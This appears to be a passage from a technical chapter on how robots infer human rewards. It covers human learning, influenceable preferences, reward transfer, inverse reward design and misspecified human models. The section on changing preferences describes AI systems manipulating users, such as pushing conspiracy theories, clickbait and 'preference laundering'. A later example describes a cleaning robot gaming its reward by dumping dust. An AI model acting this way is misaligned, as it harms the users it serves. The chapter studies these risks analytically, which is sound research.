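Behaviour can also change because a person is still learning how to do a task or what they like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, mention a demonstrator who gets quicker with practice and a listener who cannot know how much they enjoy a kind of music before hearing it. A robot that assumes these people are experts misreads their early choices. If it models their learning, those choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's choices would.

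In the simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. An expert who knows this chooses an action based on its expected result. A learner starts with no opinion, tries an action, and then tends to repeat it if they liked the fruit.

Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and β = 1. At ε = 0.1, each choice by the expert shifts the odds between "likes apples" and "likes bananas" by a factor of 5. At ε = 0.5 the actions are equivalent, so the robot learns nothing from the expert's choices. It learns nothing from the learner's first choice at any ε. But if the learner gets an apple and repeats the action, the odds for apples rise by a factor of 2.7 whatever ε is, because the robot has seen how the learner reacted to the fruit.

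To use this information, the robot simulates a learner for each candidate reward function. It computes how probable the next demonstration is for that learner, works out what reward the learner would have received, and updates the learner's estimates before the following demonstration. The likelihood is

P(τ₀, …, τₙ | R) = Π P(τᵢ | R, experience before τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the i-th demonstration.

Giles and Chan also built a small world in which four different reward functions led an expert to behave identically. Ng and Russell had identified this ambiguity, which more expert demonstrations cannot resolve. With β = 5, watching a learner eventually gave the true reward function a probability close to 1. In a five-by-five grid with slippery movement, the learner was more informative at β = 2 and the expert at β = 10. Learners are therefore more informative when an expert's choices would be noisy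 or ambiguous, though a reliable expert in a predictable world is still more informative than a learner.

The robot inferred the reward function poorly when it assumed that the demonstrator's policy was fixed. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so each began with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, a robot that assumed the demonstrator was an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Treating an expert as a learner was about as harmful. The earliest demonstrations misled the robot most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before their demonstrations are recorded.

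A roughly correct model of learning recovered much of the loss. One parameter of the simulated learner set how much it relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its current estimates. When the true value was 0.5, robots that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. But all the learners were standard reinforcement-learning programs, and people may learn in ways unlike any of these settings.

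Recency weighting would protect a robot from misleading early demonstrations, but it would also discard what the robot could learn from how the person's behaviour changed. It is the better choice when old behaviour reflects preferences the person no longer has. If the person's preferences stayed the same and their behaviour changed because they were learning, it is better to model that learning.

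### Robots that change what people want

So far the robot has only had to keep up with changes that happen anyway. A robot can also cause them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes

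T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the surroundings.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but exposure makes him want more, and he scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then H steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100·(H − 1) = 100·(H − 2). A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible reward functions, where the change is irreversible. If the changed person can be made more satisfied on average, changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

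A robot car that learned from a year of passenger ratings could find a similar strategy, driving fast until its passengers got used to speed and rated it highly. A robot has no such direct incentive if it tracks preferences with a filter and plans as if its latest estimate were permanent. But it would still accept the new preferences, regardless of what had produced them, and would accept them sooner if it forgot old feedback faster. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about retraining, which is that Bob, once converted, would ask for more of the same.

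Planning only one step ahead does not remove the problem either. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon chooses clickbait that a system with a longer horizon might avoid.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what such a system should optimise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Often rewards influence |
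| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes or make the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Cannot aim to improve on that development, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves little but inaction |
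| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it may still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

Optimising for the preferences a person starts with can harm them, even though it looks like the safest choice. One paper gives the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that optimises for his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he becomes miserable.

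Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires the system's policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

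The mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a patient who hates a rehabilitation robot's exercises at first and is later glad of them, and most people would judge that case differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be overly cautious or make a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are small and invented, but they show that each notion can fail. They also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change, so a robot that had to learn these from feedback would face a harder problem. It would also need a definition of "doing nothing", which is not obvious for a car in moving traffic.

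In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also reject treating preferences as a fixed target. They want designers to govern how a system influences people's preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, protected against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. This permits some influence, but somebody still has to decide which forms are acceptable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personal reward models but concedes the related danger of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards wishes that are commercially or politically useful, then claims to serve those wishes.

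Even asking for feedback can change preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Volume removal tends to select comparisons between nearly equal behaviours, and these comparisons may therefore create some of the preferences they are supposed to measure.

The wording of the question also affects the learned reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the question people answered to match the model the learner used to interpret their answers. Wording based on the change in expected reward improved the learned reward functions, while wording based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, helped only with larger sets of answers.

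## Using a learned reward in new surroundings

When a company moves to another floor, its manager may still want the same things from a delivery robot. After an environment shift like this, the robot can in principle keep its learned reward function and make new plans.

### Why a reward can outlast a copied policy

Suppose the manager steers the robot from the lift to her desk. The left-hand route is 10 metres long, the right-hand route is 14, and she always goes left. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions, would teach the robot to turn left at the lift. If a cabinet later blocks the left-hand corridor, the policy will still turn left. A robot that has learned that each metre travelled reduces its reward by 1 unit can plan again and go right.

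On the new floor, the robot can take an 8-metre route with 3 metres of carpet or a 12-metre route over tiles. If the manager's reward function gives a penalty of 1 for each metre travelled and a further c for each metre of carpet, the short route has a penalty of 8 + 3c and the long one has a penalty of 12. The short route is therefore better only if c is below 1.33. The old floor had no carpet, so her demonstrations there are equally likely whatever the value of c. The robot could learn nothing about c from even a thousand of them, but it could learn something from one demonstration on the new floor.

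In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for linear rewards. They compare the total features of pairs of possible behaviours in each environment. Suppose a second environment allows a difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce. Some change to the weights then affects no choice in the first environment but, if large enough, reverses a choice in the second. In the office, that change is a higher penalty for carpet.

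The reward can remain ambiguous even if the robot has encountered every feature. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point to potential shaping, which adds rewards for progress that cancel out over a whole journey and so leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a robot might learn that the action "drive forward" is valuable in itself, because on a dry floor it always brings the desk closer. On a slippery floor, the wheels may spin, and the robot would still receive reward for spinning them.

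Observing the same preferences in different environments reduces this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the reward can be recovered, up to an added constant, from experts in two sufficiently different environments. A robot could then find the best policy for any other environment with the same reward. A limited number of demonstrations always leaves some error, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward ε-transferable if the policy that is optimal for it earns a true reward within ε of the best possible in every environment of a given set.

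### Old rewards under new physics

Baur and colleagues tested whether the rewards learned by MAVRL, their method for combining four kinds of feedback, still work when the physics changes. They learned each reward under normal conditions, froze it, and used it to train a new policy in each altered environment. For comparison, they trained an imitation policy under normal conditions and did not retrain it.

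In the grid worlds, a random different action replaced the intended one with a probability of up to 0.8. At that level, each of the five actions has a probability of 0.2 whatever the robot intends, so every method scores the same as random behaviour. The two links of the pendulum were made increasingly unequal in length. For the spacecraft, gravity was increased from 10 to 12 and wind power from 0 to 25, in the simulator's units.

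In Baur and colleagues' plots for the grids and the pendulum, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback lost performance more slowly than the imitation policy and most rewards learned from a single kind. On the spacecraft task, stronger gravity and wind severely reduced the imitation policy's performance, while the reward learned from all four kinds did much better. A reward learned from demonstrations alone did better still, as it had under normal physics. Demonstrations can therefore be useful in new conditions if the robot infers a reward from them instead of copying the actions.

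The robot with a learned reward had an advantage in this test because it could retrain in the altered environment and the imitation policy could not. Real robots have this advantage only if they can simulate the new conditions or practise in them safely. The scores were still scaled for normal physics, so a falling score may mean that the task had become harder, the learned reward no longer suited it, or both. All the changes affected the results of the robot's actions, and none introduced something the person's feedback had never covered, like the carpet.

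### Choosing where to teach

A teacher who can work in several environments must choose both where to teach and what feedback to give. To compare kinds of feedback, Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who never makes mistakes (infinite β). Each piece of feedback then excludes all weights that score the rejected behaviour above the preferred one.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set of possible weights. They can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration shows only that one behaviour is the best from its starting point. Larian and colleagues express corrections and stops as special cases of comparisons, so a complete set of comparisons contains all the information the other kinds of feedback could provide. Their proof that comparisons provide strictly more information assumes that the other feedback does not already imply every ranking.

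The order reverses when there is little feedback. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in one small grid world. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons came close only with 15 or more pieces. Additional corrections and stops soon made little difference.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), begins by listing every constraint on the weights that feedback in the available environments could produce. It then works in two stages:

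1. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet on offer, until the chosen environments can supply the whole list.
2. Within those environments, it repeatedly picks the piece of feedback that adds the most new constraints, until it has covered the list.

Larian and colleagues describe the feedback chosen in the second stage as low-effort, but the algorithm assumes that every piece takes the same effort and reduces only the number of questions.

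The experiments tested HSCOT on two families of 50 simulated worlds, plain grids and grids with lava, and kept 10 worlds in each family for testing. The baseline picked the same amount of feedback at random. On the plain grids, rewards taught by HSCOT led to optimal behaviour in the test worlds with every kind of feedback. On the lava grids, behaviour came close to optimal. Random teaching fell further short of optimal in both families. The next table gives the average number of worlds each method used for teaching.

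| Feedback | Plain grids: HSCOT | Plain grids: random | Lava grids: HSCOT | Lava grids: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT used only slightly fewer worlds than random teaching in most cases, but it covered all of the constraints, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. Random teaching chose both the worlds and the feedback at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much each stage of HSCOT contributed. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake.

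A robot that is still learning the reward cannot choose its demonstrations this way. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstrations. It first visits each available environment to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the environment where the best behaviour depends most on weights that are still uncertain. On the manager's new floor, it would ask for a demonstration where the short route crosses the carpet.

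Villin and colleagues prove that, after this first phase, the largest shortfall in any of the environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the robot is given the expert's degree of randomness. If the given value is wrong, the guarantee includes an additional error. The approach makes sense where changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

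A robot may also have encountered a goal and a kind of physics separately but never together. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) train one network to describe the physics and another to describe the goal, so that the robot can recombine them. In simulation, their method handled new combinations better than earlier methods did, using a limited amount of training data from each new combination.

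### Editing the scene instead of the robot

A correction can fix a robot's behaviour in its current surroundings but leave it with the wrong explanation for why the person corrected it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a user study in which people corrected a robot through language and demonstrations as its environment changed in stages. Corrections often worked immediately, but a later change could expose a new mistake. The paper's method, FLEX, had learned the users' rewards by the end, while the rival methods got worse as they accumulated features unrelated to what the person wanted.

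*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses one source of such mistakes. When a person pushes the arm away from a laptop, as in Losey and O'Malley's coffee example, the push also changes other things, such as the arm's posture and its distance from the table edge. Ngui and colleagues let the person move the laptop instead while the robot repeats exactly the same motion, so only the moved object can explain the edit. People can also use edits to express preferences that no movement of the arm would reveal, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop.

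The method, FERRET, learns a feature φ from traces. A trace is a series of situations in which the feature gradually becomes weaker, for example as the laptop moves out from under the arm's path. FERRET uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with φ in place of the reward and β = 1, to compute the probability that an earlier situation shows more of the feature than a later one. Training adjusts a neural network so that these probabilities are high along every trace. It also encourages φ to have similar values at the start of all traces and similar values at the end. The loss comes from an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which learned only from movements of the robot. Like FERL, FERRET fits a single network and keeps no posterior. This step learns the feature but not yet how much the person cares about it.

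Ngui and colleagues compared several networks in three scenarios, with five training runs for each number of traces. In the first scenario, the robot arm had to avoid a laptop. All the networks eventually learned this from robot movements, but only one learned it equally well from edits. This "relational" network represents each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left gives it the same input as moving the hand right.

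In the second scenario, a cup stood next to the laptop. No network could learn from robot movements which of the two objects mattered. After edits that moved only the laptop, the relational network learned approximately the right feature. Two networks that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area as forbidden, and FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop.

In the third scenario, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. FERRET's networks learned this condition, but FERL could not because FERL's inputs do not include whether a cup is open. However, the training traces were robot movements, so this result supports the richer description of objects but not the edits.

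The researchers made all the traces themselves and report the accuracy in charts. The second scenario shows that editing the scene can resolve an ambiguity that robot movements cannot, but there is no evidence yet about how well untrained people would make such edits. The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

### A stated reward is evidence about familiar places

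Designers who write a reward function by hand test it only in the situations they thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function has no term for lava because she never expected the robot to encounter any. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

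Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour in her training environment. If w is the vector of true weights and φ̄ is the vector of average features of the behaviour that her function produces there, then

P(stated reward | w) = exp(β·w·φ̄) / Z(w)

Here β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same expression over every reward function she could have written. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava component of φ̄ is zero for all of these functions. The stated reward is therefore equally likely under every lava weight, and reading it leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before.

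Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of functions or treat Alice's function as a set of demonstrations. In the second approach, the robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under her function, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

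They tested both approaches in a grid world that had only dirt, grass and targets during training but included 5% lava afterwards. They paired each approach with a cautious planner, which assumes the worst of the plausible rewards. These robots entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the stated reward literally. They also coped better when two sensors whose readings had always agreed in training began to conflict. A literal robot might head for a cell that matched the target on only one sensor, while the cautious robot chose a target that matched on both.

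Every method did worse when the stated reward scored each cell using a label from a classifier that could recognise only the three familiar terrains. The literal robot went wrong when the classifier mistook lava for a target. The robots that used inverse reward design faced a harder inference problem, because they had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was. No human designers took part, and the model assumes that a designer's errors are not systematic.

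### Crossing, going round or asking

Uncertainty about the reward affects what the robot does only if the planner uses it. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a wet floor, which it never saw in training. Crossing saves 2 units compared with going round. The weight on wet floors is 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and crossing gives the wet-floor feature a value of 1.

| Choice | Reward if the weight is 0 | Reward if the weight is −10 | Average | Worst case |
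|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | −8 | 1 | −8 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximises the average reward crosses, because the expected gain is 1 unit. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that it behaves exactly as it would if the weight were known to be −1, so uncertainty about the weight has no further effect on its choice. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward goes round instead.

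Adding the same number to every route's score under one weight changes no preference, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses. If 10 is added to both scores in the column for a weight of −10, crossing is still 8 units worse than going round in that column, and the average planner still crosses. But the worst case is now 2 for crossing and 0 for going round, so the worst-case planner crosses too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point, such as staying at the start or behaving as in training. Behaviour from training worked best in their tests, although they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. If the robot went round in training, this reference point gives going round a score of 0 under both weights, as in the table.

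Caution also makes the worst-case planner give up an average of 1 unit at every wet floor. It would make the same choice if the probability of harm were one in a million, as long as that possibility was included at all. In practice, the planner uses a sample from the posterior, so its decision may depend on the sample size. The harmful weight appears with probability 0.65 in a sample of 10 and 0.995 in a sample of 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, including a giant pot of gold.

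A planner can also compromise by averaging over only the worst share of the possibilities. Crossing averages −3 over the worst 20%, so the robot goes round. Over the worst half, the two routes score the same. The designer still has to choose a share that suits the task, and one that is sensible for a wet floor may be too risky at the top of a staircase.

Often the robot can ask the manager. If she answers reliably, it crosses in the 90% of cases where the floor is harmless and goes round in the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. This is 0.8 more than the average planner gets without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for interrupting her is less than 0.8. If her answer is right only 90% of the time, the benefit falls to 0.54. The answer remains useful until her preferences change, so a reliable one would add 16 units over 20 wet floors.

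This calculation differs from the information gain used earlier to choose comparisons, because a question about a type of floor the robot will never encounter may provide as many bits but has no practical value. A question is also worth little when the answer is unlikely to change the robot's decision. For example, if the probability of harm were only 0.01, a reliable answer would add 0.08 units.

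Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to handling badly specified rewards, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends inverse reward design to do this. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, likewise recommends hedging against uncertainty and asking for help when uncertainty is too high to act well. A robot still needs to be cautious when nobody can answer in time, as when a self-driving car meets black ice.

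In the wet-floor example, the probability of 0.1 came entirely from the prior, because the robot had no feedback about wet floors. A hierarchical prior could give a better estimate if the robot had already learned how people in other buildings feel about wet floors. Even then, the robot could not recognise a wet floor unless at least one of its features measured wetness.

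## When the robot's model of the person is wrong

A misspecified model of the person is more dangerous than missing feedback because the posterior may be narrow and still wrong. A robot that has never had feedback about wet floors can at least represent its ignorance as a broad posterior. Every likelihood assumes something about which alternatives a person considered, how reliably they choose and what they notice. Earlier sections described two false assumptions, that a driver has no routines and that preferences never change.

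Bayes' rule compares the robot's hypotheses with one another. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so even if all the hypotheses predict the person badly, the least bad one still ends up with almost all the probability.

### Options the person never had

Suppose the office manager can send the delivery robot by route A or route B. Route C, through a courtyard, is also available, but she doesn't know the courtyard is open. The robot has two hypotheses about her, each with probability 0.5, and β = 1.

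| Route | Score under hypothesis 1 | Score under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

She picks A. Between A and B, this choice has probability 0.731 under both hypotheses, so it says nothing about C. But the robot thinks that she also considered C and turned it down:

P(A | hypothesis 1) = e / (e + 1 + e³) = 0.114

P(A | hypothesis 2) = e / (e + 1 + 1) = 0.576

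The choice favours hypothesis 2 by about 5 to 1. After three such choices the odds are about 128 to 1, and hypothesis 1 has a probability of 0.008. If hypothesis 1 is true, the robot is now 99% sure that she has no interest in the route she would like best.

Further choices make the error worse. Even a choice of B favours hypothesis 2 by 5 to 1, because the two hypotheses differ only in their score for C. After ten choices of either kind, the odds exceed 10 million to 1.

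The robot could notice that something is wrong because she never chooses C. Under hypothesis 2, she would choose C 21% of the time, so the probability of her never choosing it is only 0.09 over ten choices and less than 0.01 over 20. The posterior does not show this mismatch, so the designer has to add a separate check or a further hypothesis. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she doesn't know about C, the probability of hypothesis 1 falls only to 0.40 after three choices and is back at 0.48 after ten.

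*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) identified and classified the ways a robot can be wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

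Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a person could choose from. In four simulated grid worlds with lava, a program standing in for the person chose the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. They compared the robot's reward with that of a robot that knew the true set. The median loss was zero in every class of mismatch, because the robot's plan often stayed the same. The average loss was at most 0.23 in four classes and 2.06 in the fifth, in which only the robot's set contained the best route overall and the person's set included some routes that the robot's lacked.

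When its model of the person is wrong, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Among the routes the robot thought were available to the person, that one was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mismatches between the routes a person considers and the routes the robot assumes they consider do no harm on average. This holds if the person would choose the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, because every harmful mismatch is then offset by the reverse mismatch, which helps by the same amount. Real blind spots are less symmetrical. The robot learned a very inaccurate reward when the simulated person considered only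 routes that ended at the goal, though a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava.

They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmful class less likely. If the person chooses something outside the set, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. This advice would not have helped with the courtyard, where the robot's set was already too large. In the grid worlds, overly large sets tended to make the robot underconfident, but the courtyard robot became overconfident because its two hypotheses differed only on the route that the manager never considered.

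### Bad planning or strange wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot separate a person's errors from their rewards using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases, and an observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

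For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the observed policy. The manager who always chooses the wide arc may want clearance and plan well. She may want collisions and always do whatever is worst for causing them, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. The Boltzmann rule contains the same ambiguity, since

exp(β·R) = exp((−β)·(−R))

A person with the reversed reward function and a negative β would behave identically. The robot's model excludes this person because the designer assumed that β is positive.

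Observing people in different environments can reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but it does not help a robot that makes no assumptions about the person's planner. Even if the robot knew the person's whole policy, it could not rule out any reward function, so it would risk at least half of the worst possible loss whatever it did.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not solve the problem of having too many explanations, because trivial ones are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner p and the reward function R. Adding one instruction, "apply p to R", to any such program produces the person's policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a trivial explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Reversing the signs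 of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length.

A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program lengths depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that reward learning can work. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. A designer can build in such "normative assumptions", for example that β is positive, but the robot's conclusions then depend on assumptions that no amount of observed behaviour can confirm.

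### How wrong the model can be

All models of people are wrong to some degree, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a discouraging and an encouraging answer.

The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward parameters are so far from those the robot infers that the squared error exceeds half the largest that the parameter space allows. The proof constructs a demonstrator whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, and a real person is very unlikely to behave that way.

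The encouraging theorem excludes these demonstrators by assuming that the likelihood is strongly log-concave in the reward weights. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · average KL(person ‖ model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. A better model of the person thus guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

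The limit may still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for people who undervalue later rewards. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is 0.98, with five actions and rewards of at most 1, their bound is 500, which excludes almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring. Simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go astray, undervalued later rewards, misjudged a spacecraft's engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, small errors in the robot's model of the demonstrator produced small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then trained an imitation policy on landing attempts by ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the robot's model from an expert pilot towards this policy, the reward error fell steadily.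 However, the robot had to infer only the position of the landing pad, and the policy pooled all ten pilots, which removed the differences between them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the reward error exceeds a given threshold, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their conditions cover every possible departure. The encouraging theorem applies only to people who satisfy log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

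In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested larger errors in the robot's model of the person. On randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation, a robot that assumed Boltzmann choices did very badly when the person was irrational in some other way. But in many cases it did much better when it assumed the right type of irrationality, even at the wrong strength. So if a driver looks only a few seconds ahead, the robot may need only a rough model of that short-sightedness.

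### Learning how reliable a person is

β is the simplest part of the model to correct. Many designers set it to 1 for all feedback, although steering a robot with an awkward joystick is harder than choosing between two videos. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate β to each kind of feedback. They gave the person a known reward function to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable.

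In simulated grid worlds, the fitted values of β came from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. When the simulated person was very unreliable, a robot using the fitted values did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and almost as well as one given the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the corridor example, suppose the manager wants clearance but her true β is 0.5, so she chooses the arc only 62% of the time. The majority of five answers will be wrong 28% of the time. When it is, a robot that assumes β = 3 will be at least 95% sure of the wrong hypothesis and may stop asking questions. With the correct β, a three-to-two majority gives only 62% confidence, and with β = 0.1, 52%. Underestimating β mostly slows learning. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting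 ones whatever positive β the robot assumes.

Fitting β can also compensate for some systematic errors. It helped with people who undervalued later rewards and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For that last group, the best-fitting β varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over well to an unknown one. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

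The value of β also determines which type of feedback the robot should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but that comparisons were more informative from unreliable ones, even when both types of feedback had the same β. An unreliable demonstrator often does something that reveals little about the reward, but for a comparison, the robot can choose two behaviours that differ in a useful way. Assuming that demonstrations were reliable was also the most harmful mistake in MAVRL's corruption test.

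Seven people then gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world with slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small, and the researchers told participants which rewards to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt a known reward function for calibration may be difficult.

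A robot can avoid calibration by estimating β and the reward function together:

P(R, β | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | R, β) · P(R) · P(β)

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to β = 0.2 and β = 2, and the manager chooses the arc four times and the quick pass twice. A robot with β fixed at 2 would give "keep well clear of people" a probability of 0.98. The joint estimate is only 0.68, because the mixed choices also raise the probability of β = 0.2 from 0.5 to 0.78.

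*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) applies this idea to people who may be novices at the task. A robot that recognises a novice can offer more help and be more careful about copying them. One version of the method updates its beliefs about a fixed list of combinations of reward and expertise, which is fast but fails if no combination on the list is close to the person's. Another version searches a continuous range for the best-fitting combination.

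In simulations by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, the joint estimate's errors were on average about 100 times smaller than those of robots with incorrect assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise. Because the comparison robots were wrong by design, this result is better evidence that false assumptions cause large errors than that the joint estimate is accurate. The method also requires every weight to be zero or positive. This rules out the reversed reward function in advance, so the method relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

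### Missing and misleading features

A robot cannot learn a preference about something it does not measure. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of over 100 papers, traces many failures in robot learning to differences between what the person pays attention to and what the robot represents. In one example from the review, a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects dumps dust on the floor and sweeps it up again, because its features do not include the dust it adds.

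They define the alignment between the robot's features φ_R and the person's features φ_H as

−min Σ ‖F·φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of features in φ_R)

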